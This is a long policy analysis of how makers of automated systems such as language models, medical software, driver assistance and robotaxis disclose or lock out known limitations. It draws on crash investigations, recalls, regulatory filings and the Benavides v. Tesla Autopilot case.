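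Drivers most need the display in that situation. It showed what the system had detected, so they had to infer from a missing symbol that the system had not detected something they could see through the windscreen. The stroke specialist with the quiet phone has to make a similar inference. A system can give an explicit warning only if it can detect that it is near a limit. A car with a fixed speed threshold can do this, and could display "will not brake for stopped cars" whenever it passes 65 mph, though drivers might well stop noticing a message that appears on every motorway trip.

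No published study seems to have measured how many owners opened the manual page that describes a particular limit. Surveys on whether people read the manual don't measure this, because someone who only looked up how to pair a phone can truthfully answer yes. Carmakers that put the manual on the car's screen could count how often drivers open each page, as developers of hospital software could have counted views of the source attributes.

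### Whether software developers read model cards

Like a hospital's procurement team and unlike a driver, a programmer usually chooses a language model once, without time pressure, and with the training to understand a test score. If model cards work for anyone, they should work for programmers. Yet most research on the cards is about how model developers write them.

The best-known experiment on model documentation is in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (2023). Bhat, Coursey and colleagues first compared published model cards with the original proposal for them and found a large gap. They then built DocML, a tool that works inside the program data scientists use to develop a model. It prompts them to fill in missing sections of the card as they go, particularly those on ethics, and helps them keep the card consistent with the code. In a laboratory study, the prompts helped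 people produce better documentation.

Prompting at that moment makes sense for deliberate gaps. A data scientist who decides not to collect recordings of children knows about the gap then, but may not think of it when writing the card three months later. But the experiment tested only the first of the five steps. It didn't check whether anyone at another company chose a different model, or used the same one more carefully, because of the cards.

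For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), Jiang, Synovic and colleagues interviewed 12 people who reuse models from Hugging Face. They described problems including missing information and models that performed worse than their developers claimed. People who report these problems have evidently read some documentation and found it inadequate. Twelve interviews can't show how many others never read it, and someone who has found several model cards unreliable has a good reason to skip the next one and test the model instead.

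Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues studied understanding more directly in *Interactive Model Cards* (2022). They showed 30 people ordinary cards and an interactive version that let readers try the model on their own examples. Some participants were experts, and others were analysts who use models in their work without specialist training. The researchers concluded that careful design and interactivity matter for people without specialist knowledge. An interactive card could be particularly useful for finding gaps that the developer described vaguely. For example, the company planning a Welsh helpline could type in a Welsh question and look at the answer. However, the researchers gave participants the cards, so the study can't show whether those people would have opened one themselves.

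The experiment at Hugging Face is one indirect sign that having a model card affects people's choices. Poorly documented models gained some downloads after an employee wrote detailed cards for them. Some programmers may have read the new cards and felt more confident, while others may have found the models more easily because the pages contained more words to search for. Neither explanation requires anyone to have read the limitations section, and a reader who took that section seriously might have decided not to download the model.

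Page views wouldn't show whether people read a model's card either. On Hugging Face the card is the model's main page, so visitors who want only the files still open it. Programmers can also download a model by name in code, without visiting the page. No study appears to have measured how many of the companies that build on a model have read what its card says about limits. Researchers could ask these companies to name one situation that their model's developer doesn't support, and compare the answers with the card.

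Users are even less likely than deployers to learn of the gaps. Someone who phones the Welsh helpline has no reason to know which model is answering, let alone to look up its model card. If the company knows the model is weak in Welsh, it has to pass that on in a form callers will hear in time, such as an offer at the start of the call to speak to a person.

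## Whether regulators and investigators learn of the gaps

Regulators and investigators can sometimes demand evidence that users can't, such as a company's test results. A regulator may require documents before it allows a product onto the market, and accident investigators can take the recording modules out of a wrecked car. What they learn depends on what the developer has to tell them and when, and on whether the developer knows about the gap.

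| Route | Who supplies the information | When | What usually stays confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing before release | The developer, if the product needs approval | Before the public uses the product | Trade secrets and most technical detail |
| Incident report | The developer | Within days of learning of an incident | Details that the company claims as business secrets |
| Investigation | The developer, witnesses and the product itself | Usually after a crash, an injury or a run of complaints | Material that the agency agrees to withhold |
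| Court discovery | Both sides in a lawsuit | Usually after someone has suffered harm and sued | Documents that the judge lets the parties keep private |
| Leak | An employee or other insider | At any time | Whatever the insider didn't have or didn't pass on |

Only filings before release reliably come before harm.

### The FDA's list of unfixed defects

The list of "unresolved anomalies" that a company files with the FDA comes closer to a list of deliberate gaps than the other filings compared here, because it covers defects the company knows about and has decided not to fix.

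A reviewer sees the list and the company's reasons before the device reaches a patient, and can challenge them. For the monitor that misreads the pulse whenever two alarms sound together, the company might write that this is rare and that a nurse would notice. The reviewer can ask how often two alarms sound together on a busy ward, and the FDA can delay or reject the device if the answer is unsatisfactory.

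The list is for defects, though, so a developer may reasonably leave out something the software does by design. If the FDA regulated cruise control, Ford's rule about stationary vehicles might never appear on such a list, because software that follows the rule is working as specified. A reviewer would have to find the rule in the design documents or test results. Similarly, a lack of testing on children is not a defect in the software, so the reviewer has to notice from the study data that no children were included.

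The list also doesn't have to reach the people who use the device. It is part of the company's submission, but the public summary doesn't have to include it, and companies largely decide for themselves which workarounds to pass on. There are decent reasons not to publish every defect, since trivial bugs would make the important ones harder to find and details of a security flaw could help an attacker, but neither justifies withholding a defect that can change a patient's reading.

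### Driver assistance needs no approval

US carmakers certify that their own models meet federal safety standards before selling them. When Ford built the two Mach-Es that later crashed, no minimum federal standards covered their driver-assistance features, as the NTSB notes. Ford therefore had no federal approval form on which to disclose that its cruise control does not respond to stationary vehicles at high speed. NHTSA could find out by asking, reading complaints or investigating. It requested Ford's internal documents on the subject in 2025, the year after the crashes killed three people.

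California requires approval for cars that drive themselves. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of its new deployment rules, a manufacturer applying for its first permit must file a "comprehensive description" of its safety case and the evidence behind it. It must also file data from its test driving, including copies of the past year's collision reports to NHTSA and, for driverless cars, a summary of the times cars got stuck. The DMV may consult outside experts about the safety case.

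These filings give the state a chance to learn of a gap before the public does. But the DMV receives a description of the safety case, and that description could easily omit an assumption such as "the vans will not meet temporary lights." The rules also don't cover systems like BlueCruise, which a driver has to supervise.

### Crash reports depend on the carmaker finding out

NHTSA monitors driver-assistance features already on the road partly through a standing order it issued in July 2021. Manufacturers must report certain crashes if a system that both steers and controls speed was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. According to the NTSB, a crash qualifies if someone dies or goes to hospital, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user is involved, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle needs towing. Separate requirements apply to self-driving cars. NHTSA publishes most of the reported information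 on its website.

At the time of the Ford crashes, manufacturers had one day to report the more serious cases and five days to report the rest. Since June 16, 2025, they have had five days for all of them. The count begins when the manufacturer learns of the crash, which probably matters more than the extra days. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks after it happened, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when NTSB investigators contacted it for details, and then informed NHTSA as the order requires. A fatal crash can therefore be missing from NHTSA's database for a month without anyone breaking the rule.

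Ford's cars already had some of the equipment needed to report sooner. Both cars were in programmes that sent driving data to the company, but the data didn't include whether the airbags had deployed. The Philadelphia car automatically called 911 after the crash, but the crash data it sent to Ford didn't show whether BlueCruise was on.

Tesla collects far more data from its cars than other carmakers do, and data its cars had transmitted was the source for 83% of its incident reports. It reported 2,439 incidents between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of all reports. All other carmakers combined reported roughly 430. Ford submitted 35, and nine carmakers reported fewer than ten each. Lane centring was nonetheless common outside Tesla, with 54% of 2023 models from a group of other large carmakers having it.

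The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes. The counts are also a poor guide to which cars are safest, because a company that looks for crashes will report more of them than one that waits to be told. Tesla's cars may crash more often with these systems on, or Tesla may learn about more of its crashes.

Even a complete database would not directly show that a gap was deliberate. A report can record that a car hit a stationary vehicle while driver assistance was on, but NHTSA would still have to notice a pattern and ask whether the manufacturer had designed the car to behave that way. If half of the relevant crashes are missing, the pattern takes about twice as long to appear. The database also covers only crashes that have already happened.

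### Data that carmakers don't have to record

Investigators who hear about a crash may find that the car kept no useful record of it. Federal rules for crash recorders cover information such as speed, but not whether driver assistance was on. In December 2024, NHTSA extended the recording period in these rules from 5 seconds to 20, but still didn't require data about automation.

Most of what the NTSB learned about BlueCruise's behaviour in the two crashes came from data that Ford had chosen to record. In San Antonio, the main BlueCruise module saved nothing. Ford suggested that the module had lost power, but police photographs and video show the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash, so the car still had some electricity. In Philadelphia, the module stored only the last two seconds before impact, which was not enough to establish how the car ahead had moved or whether it had hidden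 the stopped cars from view.

Ford also had to help investigators retrieve and decrypt the data, which for the eye-tracking module required a special tool from a supplier. The NTSB said that without this help, neither its investigators nor the local police could have determined that BlueCruise was on. Police who don't get such help may record a similar crash as ordinary distracted driving, and the carmaker and NHTSA may never learn that driver assistance was on.

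The NTSB first recommended standards for recording automation data in 2017, and has now closed those recommendations as "unacceptable action". In letters of April 14, 2026, NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA for two replacements, though NHTSA doesn't have to comply. Cars with these systems would have to notify the manufacturer automatically of any reportable crash, and their recorders would have to store whether the automation was available and engaged, what alerts it gave, and any system faults.

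Better recorders might still not reveal a gap like Ford's. The NTSB's minimum list doesn't include what the sensors detected, which was the missing fact in San Antonio. Also, a system that ignores a stopped car by design has no fault to record. NHTSA could add sensor detections to the list, since the NTSB describes it as a minimum.

The NTSB is unusually open about what it receives. It told Ford that the public would be able to read Ford's reply to the recommendations, and that it would treat a confidential reply as no reply. However, its investigations come late, and this report came out two years after the crashes.

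### Lawsuits, leaks and the Cruise reports

A lawsuit can uncover documents that no regulator has requested. In a US civil case, each side can require the other to produce relevant internal records and can question the other's engineers under oath. This might uncover a memo showing when a company accepted a gap and which alternatives it rejected. But someone usually has to suffer harm before there is a case. Even then, a regulator that isn't involved may never see the documents, because judges can allow companies to keep them confidential and a settlement can end the case before any become public.

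Leaks can reveal gaps earlier, but nobody can count on them. In November 2023, The Intercept, citing internal company material, reported that the robotaxi company Cruise had kept its cars on the road despite knowing they had trouble recognising children. According to the report, Cruise's own safety assessments included the concern that the cars might not take extra care around children.

Cruise replied that it gave children the highest safety priority and that none of its cars had hit a child on the road. It estimated the risk of such a collision at one every 300 million miles.

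Cruise's clean record couldn't confirm its estimate of one collision with a child per 300 million miles. Waymo, a much larger operator, drove a total of 61.5 million miles over a period starting in 2023, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. At Cruise's estimated rate, a company driving that far would expect about 0.2 collisions with children. If the true risk were five times higher, it would expect about one and could easily have none. Cruise presumably based its estimate on simulations and tests that outsiders couldn't examine.

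If Cruise knew that its cars handled children badly and released the cars anyway, this was a deliberate gap. Cruise in effect replied that the cars handled children acceptably, which would make the remaining danger a residual risk. Readers can't tell which account is right from the published extracts without knowing what the rest of the company's files contained.

The leak became public before any known collision between a Cruise car and a child. California's regulator had already taken its main action in October 2023, when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of the company's cars struck and dragged a pedestrian.

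### What Waymo had declared about closed freeway lanes

On November 11, 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of them had just entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. A DMV spokesperson called the "recurring incursions" into construction zones an imminent hazard to the public, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the ban covers commercial service and driverless testing.

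Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) sets out the conditions the DMV approved in November 2025, which include freeways, all speed limits, all hours, and all rain and fog. It specifically rules out only widespread snow or ice on the road. Waymo adds that it may restrict its cars "around certain road features", without naming any. The document doesn't mention construction closures. Excluding them was possible, since Mercedes-Benz's 2023 permit for Drive Pilot ruled out construction zones.

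Waymo had formally told the state that its cars could drive on freeways, with no exception for roadworks. California requires companies to certify that their cars can't drive themselves outside their declared operational design domain (ODD), but this rules out very little when the domain is as broad as Waymo's.

Waymo's recall filings show when it learned of the problem. The chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) runs from April to June, and later reports cover the autumn:

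| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six events in Phoenix, Waymo cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into freeway lanes under construction |
| June 8 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| June 25 | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving with updated software |
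| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| November 9 | Three more, apparently the ones near Burlingame |
| November 11 | The DMV bars Waymo from California's freeways |
| November 20 | Waymo announces another recall |

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports the autumn incidents, and *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) gives the date of the second recall.

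In the June recall, Waymo described a defect in which its cars sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. After the April and May events, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on new software, which was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority, and slow the car when it might be in one.

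None of these documents shows that Waymo knew about the weakness when it began freeway service and chose to leave it. On this evidence, the trouble with closures was a fault that Waymo discovered in use and tried to fix, not a deliberate gap. The autumn is harder to judge, because eight incidents in about five weeks strongly suggested that the fix was incomplete. If Waymo had concluded this and carried on, it would have been knowingly running cars that couldn't handle closed lanes, but it is unclear when Waymo reached that conclusion.

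### How early the regulators knew about Waymo's problem

NHTSA had Waymo's first recall report by June 17, nearly five months before California's ban. The DMV also knew about the May incidents, since its spokesperson said in November that the new incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions". It isn't clear whether the DMV had imposed any of those restrictions. Waymo told Quartz (2026) in June that it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily.

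The regulators therefore learned of a dangerous weakness before it had hurt anyone, as far as is known. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents, so crash reports could not have revealed the weakness.

California's new reporting rules might not have provided it in time either. Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* describes draft rules that would require companies with deployed cars to report system failures every quarter. A report for the last quarter of 2026 wouldn't be due until the quarter was over. It is also unclear whether a car driving smoothly into a closed lane would count as a "system failure".

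The warning in June came from the recall system, which works when a manufacturer accepts that its product has a safety defect. Waymo accepted this, but Ford maintains that investigators found no defects in BlueCruise. Unless NHTSA disagrees and presses for a recall, Ford has no recall report to file. Regulators can therefore learn of a mistake through a recall report more easily than they can learn of a gap the manufacturer left on purpose.

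Knowing about the problem in June didn't prevent the incidents in October, partly because regulators divide the work. In *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026), California's utilities commission approved an expansion of Waymo's passenger service on August 14, seven weeks after freeway driving resumed. The commission reviews the plan for passengers' safety but leaves driving safety to the DMV, which had approved the larger area the previous November.

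San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled Waymos could block its trolley tracks, and pointed to the San Francisco power outage. Commission staff asked Waymo how it protects riders and the public during major disruptions, but ruled the objection outside the scope of their review. An outsider who foresees a problem may have to work out which agency is allowed to consider it.

The public heard later than the regulators. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), the DMV's order of November 11 didn't become public until November 17. Recall notices didn't inform the public either, because manufacturers send them to owners and dealers. Waymo owns all its cars, so it had nobody to notify in the June recall, and its passengers got no letter.

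Waymo's interim remedy in the November recall of 4,488 vehicles is to keep the cars off freeways. This makes freeway closures an enforced gap, at least until Waymo has a fix it trusts. The DMV will keep its ban until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. After the June software update, the DMV has good reason to ask for on-road evidence.

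## When disclosing a gap is enough and when it must be closed or locked out

Waymo could lock its cars out of freeways because it owns and runs all of them. A developer that sells its product can build in a lock too, but often it only documents the limit and leaves the customer to deal with it. The argument for relying on disclosure has three premises. No system handles every situation, so banning products with gaps would keep everything off the market. A product that handles only some situations can still save lives. And users who know about the gaps can handle those situations themselves.

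The first premise is hard to dispute, and the second is true of some products. Homendy's *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* cites a finding by the insurers' research group IIHS that rear-end crashes fell by 50% when cars had both forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Those systems had large gaps: according to a court filing by Tesla (2025), even in 2019 carmakers designed them to react only to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane. Delaying their release until they could also handle a car parked side-on would have led to more deaths.

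The evidence is weaker for partial automation, which steers as well as controlling speed. Homendy cites IIHS research from 2024 that found no lower crash rates with these systems and concluded that they are mainly a convenience. If a feature saves few lives, its benefit is less likely to outweigh the deaths that a gap causes.

### What an informed user needs

The third premise holds only if users know about the gap, recognise the situation when it occurs, and still have time to act.

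| Gap | Does the user know? | Can the user recognise the situation? | Is there time to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language software and texts under 100 tokens | Yes, if the programmer reads the model card | Yes, by counting | Yes |
| Eye-screening software and pregnancy | Yes, if clinic staff read the label | Yes, by asking the patient | Yes, before taking the photograph |
| Stroke software and arteries it doesn't check | Often unclear | Only by reading the scan | Perhaps, if the radiologist is quick |
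| Ford's cruise control and stopped cars above 65 mph | No, because the manual leaves it out | The driver can see the stopped car, but not that the cruise control will ignore it | A few seconds |

A written limit can work in the first two rows because someone can check before the system acts. Still, a few lines of code could make the software reject short texts, so nobody would have to remember the limit. Ford's rule fails at the first step. Printing it in the manual would fix that, but drivers tend to forget limits they have read about but never encountered, and some hit obstacles they were looking at.

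### Design first, warning last

Safety engineers have a standard way to decide when a warning is enough. ISO 14971, the international standard on managing the risks of medical devices, ranks the available measures. The manufacturer should first try to make the design itself safe, then build protection such as an alarm or a lock into the device or its manufacture, and last give users information, including warnings and training. The European Union's Medical Devices Regulation uses the same order.

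For the fracture software that doesn't support children, changing the design would mean training and testing it on children's X-rays. Protection would mean reading the patient's age from the file and refusing to analyse a child's scan. The warning is a line in the label. The first two measures help whoever is on duty, but the warning helps only if the doctor has read it and remembers it when treating a child.

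The order doesn't require a manufacturer to close every gap. The manufacturer can move down the list when a better measure isn't practicable, and it can weigh the remaining risk against the benefits. Disputes are then mostly about what counts as practicable. Locks also have drawbacks. A steering feature that switches off mid-bend may be more dangerous than one that keeps steering.

In letters of April 2026, the NTSB applied similar thinking to cars. It asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on keeping drivers engaged "by design" and on setting maximum speeds for automation according to what the whole system can do. For Ford, that could mean capping hands-free mode at 65 mph, so that it never runs at speeds where the cruise control ignores stationary vehicles. The NTSB asked Ford to consider the system's capabilities when deciding how far drivers may exceed the speed limit,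 though it didn't ask for a 65 mph cap.

### Foreseeable misuse

A warning is only useful if people follow it, and manufacturers can often predict that some won't. ISO 14971 requires them to consider *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which is use they didn't intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". A driver who looks at a phone while the car steers is misusing the feature in a predictable way.

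Drivers also learn to get around safeguards. Homendy describes a 2024 study by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which drivers learned the sequence of a car's attention alerts and used the intervals between them to do other things. A safeguard that works in its first week may therefore be less effective after a few months.

A manufacturer can't be at fault for every misuse of its product, because people can misuse anything. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment Opinion* describes how far companies must go to make their products foolproof as an old question in product law. A sensible answer depends on how common the misuse is, how much harm it can do and how cheaply the manufacturer could prevent it. By that measure, a warning is least adequate when the manufacturer has records of people ignoring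 it and could have locked out the misuse instead.

### Who decides where Autopilot runs

Tesla and the NTSB have disagreed for years about whether disclosing a gap is enough. Tesla's Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with a steering feature called Autosteer. In May 2016, a driver using Autopilot died in Williston, Florida, in the first fatal US crash involving partial automation. The NTSB then recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, restrict such systems "to those conditions for which they were designed" and get better at detecting inattentive drivers. Tesla did not respond, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

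Tesla's manual for the 2019 Model S described Autosteer as "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads". It told drivers not to use the feature on city streets, in construction zones or where pedestrians or cyclists might be present. But the car let them switch it on there, so Tesla had disclosed the gap without locking it out.

Tesla has defended that choice by arguing that, under SAE International guidance, the driver of a Level 2 car decides when and where to use the system. It also notes that of the more than 70 models that offered driver assistance in 2019, only the Cadillac CT6 used a *geofence*, a lock based on the car's location, and Tesla considers the Cadillac's hands-free system a different kind of product. Autopilot followed lane markings with its cameras rather than a map, and weather and traffic change constantly, so Tesla saw little use for a map-based lock.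 It adds that a lock would have denied drivers a safety feature on other roads and reduced the data it could collect for improvements.

Industry practice is relevant to whether Tesla deserves punishment, but it doesn't show that the practice was safe. The technical argument is weaker, because the car already limited its cruise control to 45 mph away from highways and limited-access roads, so it had some way of telling what kind of road it was on. A lock might still have needed better data, since a mistaken lock would annoy drivers more than a mistaken speed cap. The safety-benefits argument is the oddest, because Tesla was counting benefits from roads where its own manual told people not to use the feature.

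NHTSA has changed its position on this. Tesla says NHTSA rejected the NTSB's recommendations in 2020. NHTSA later concluded that Autopilot's controls didn't do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla recalled the cars but still didn't restrict Autosteer to the roads it was meant for. NHTSA then opened another investigation into whether the recall was adequate, noting 20 crashes since the recall.

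Restricting where a system can operate wouldn't prevent every crash. Ford limits its hands-free mode, BlueCruise, to approved roads, and both fatal BlueCruise crashes happened on those roads. That may be why the NTSB's latest recommendations concentrate on speed and attention.

### The Key Largo crash

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury considered a gap that had been disclosed but not locked out. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road, a two-lane country road in Key Largo, Florida. He pressed the accelerator, overriding the 45 mph cap and taking the car to 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

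The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither braked nor sounded an alarm. Apparently about a minute before the crash, it had displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while the driver was pressing the accelerator.

McGee testified that he understood the car would not stop for stop signs and that driving safely was his job. But he also thought it would stop for a parked car, and he had never looked at the manual. In three months of owning the car, he had 23 "strikeouts", in which the car locked him out of Autopilot for inattention. After a lockout, he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla's records showed this, but the company did not significantly restrict his use.

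### Each side's case

The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had a geofence, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Their experts argued that Autopilot had made McGee complacent, so he reached for the phone because he expected the car to make up for his inattention. CBT News reported that their lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, described the case as an indictment of Tesla's "reckless and unsafe deployment of its system", not of autonomous vehicles in general.

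Tesla blamed McGee alone. He was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, and Tesla argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It said the car had detected the Tahoe in "shadow mode", which collects data for future features and cannot brake or steer. Braking for objects outside the lane would have produced more false alarms, and Tesla says the plaintiffs offered no evidence to the contrary.

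The hardest issue for the plaintiffs was whether a geofence would have changed the outcome. Their own experts accepted that a geofence wouldn't have stopped McGee from accelerating, and other drivers run that stop sign without Autopilot. One expert conceded she couldn't know whether he would have left his phone alone in an ordinary car. Still, people probably take fewer risks when they know nothing else is steering, and the plaintiffs only had to persuade the jury that Autopilot's design was a substantial cause.

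Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom threw out claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation, but let the claims about design and warnings proceed. She wrote that the manual's warnings appeared to be "accurate, clear, and unambiguous", without ruling on whether they were adequate. Under Florida law, failing to read a warning normally defeats a claim that it was inadequate, unless the manufacturer's own choices kept the person from reading it. The plaintiffs' expert said the manual was hard to reach on the car's touchscreen. The dashboard messages did reach McGee, but the judge considered them closer to instructions than warnings because they didn't mention the danger of ignoring them.

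Tesla also argued that it had no duty to warn about the danger of not watching the road because that danger was obvious. The judge thought the question was instead whether people would find it obvious that they couldn't rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and that a reasonable juror could conclude that McGee saw himself as a captain with a capable copilot.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs in a separate case, according to Fortune (2025). It is unclear how much the missing geofence mattered to the jurors compared with the other alleged defects.

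Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" the verdict, Claims Journal (2026) reported. Tesla then appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have backed Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, and so have several business groups. A U.S. Chamber of Commerce case page (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and no decision appears to have followed.

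Part of the appeal concerns only the size of the punitive award. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensation. If the cap applies to the full $129 million in compensation, the $200 million award is well within it. If it applies only to Tesla's share, the limit is about $128 million. Tesla wants the punitive award removed altogether, and Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to justify one.

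Tesla has a strong precedent against punitive damages. In *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, a Florida appeals court rejected them in 2025, partly because Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misuse. Warnings may therefore protect a company from punitive damages even if they don't protect it from compensatory damages. Unless the Eleventh Circuit reverses the whole verdict, a company that discloses a gap in its manual but doesn't block use of the system in that situation can't count on the manual to end a lawsuit.

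### When the gap is a group of people

A driver who reads that a feature doesn't work in snow can wait for the snow to clear, but a six-year-old with a broken arm can't wait out a gap that excludes children. Very few AI devices have labels that specifically cover children. When a gap applies to a group of people, they can learn from an accurate disclosure that the product isn't for them, and a lock prevents them from using it. A lock that would be right for a car on the wrong road can therefore be unfair to a patient. The developer saves the cost of a study, while the people left out bear the consequences.

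Developers can reply that giving a group software that hasn't been tested on them may be worse than giving them none. Suppose 100 people from an untested group have an eye disease, and 40 of them would see a specialist without screening software. With the software, only the people it flags see one. If it catches 70 of the 100, 30 more people see a specialist than would without it, but if it catches only 30, 10 fewer do. Nobody can say which will happen, because the software hasn't been tested on this group.

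This is a good reason not to release the software to that group without testing it on them first, but it is a poor reason to put off that testing year after year. The answer also depends on what care people already have. In a city where 95 of the 100 would see a specialist anyway, the software could do little good and a lot of harm, but in a village with no specialist, even a mediocre version might help.

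Withholding the software from everyone until it also works for children would treat both groups equally, but it would deprive adults of a useful tool without helping children. A regulator could instead approve the adult version on condition that the company studies the software in children by a fixed date. US law has a similar requirement for many new drugs, which their makers must study in children unless the FDA waives or defers the requirement. In the meantime, a hospital could run the software on children's X-rays without showing doctors the results, and compare those results with the radiologists' reports.

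Speakers of a poorly supported language can protect themselves to some extent. A caller to the Welsh helpline will notice clumsy Welsh immediately but may not notice a wrong answer about a benefit payment. Having a Welsh-speaking employee check the answers would cost more than a disclaimer, but it would give callers a service they can use.

### Developers' objections to full disclosure

Developers worry that a written record of known gaps will be used against them in court, and it can be. Judge Bloom noted evidence that Tesla let people use Autopilot in conditions where the company "knew the technology was unlikely to succeed", and a manual that rules out certain roads helps prove that knowledge. But a company that hides the gap risks a stronger claim that it failed to warn, and its internal files may be revealed anyway. The surest way to reduce the legal risk is to block the system from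 being used in situations it doesn't handle.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) also objects to liability more broadly, calling verdicts like this one an "innovation tax" and pointing out that Tesla might have avoided the risk by offering no driver assistance at all. Losing emergency braking would be serious because it prevents crashes, but the argument is less persuasive for a feature that mainly makes driving more comfortable. Automatic steering also changes how drivers behave, so it seems reasonable to expect a company that adds it to add better monitoring too.

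Another worry, which DGITM raised about lists of hazards, is that rivals could use disclosures to imitate a system. But drivers don't need that much detail. "Will not slow for stopped vehicles above 65 mph" describes what the car does, which a rival could learn by buying and testing one. The developer can give the sensor data to a regulator in confidence.

Some disclosures would help people do harm, such as a precise account of how to get past a language model's safeguards. The developer can tell the public that the weakness exists and give the details only to deployers who have to defend against it. Ordinary weaknesses, such as a hospital's fracture software being untested on children, don't need this caution because knowing about them doesn't help anyone mount an attack.

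The last objection is that full disclosure would be too long to read. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that requiring warnings about obvious risks will lead people to ignore warnings altogether. Manufacturers can address this by listing the few deadly gaps first. But if drivers ignore long lists of warnings, the defence that Tesla's manual contained several pages of them is weaker, and carmakers have more reason to lock out unsafe uses.
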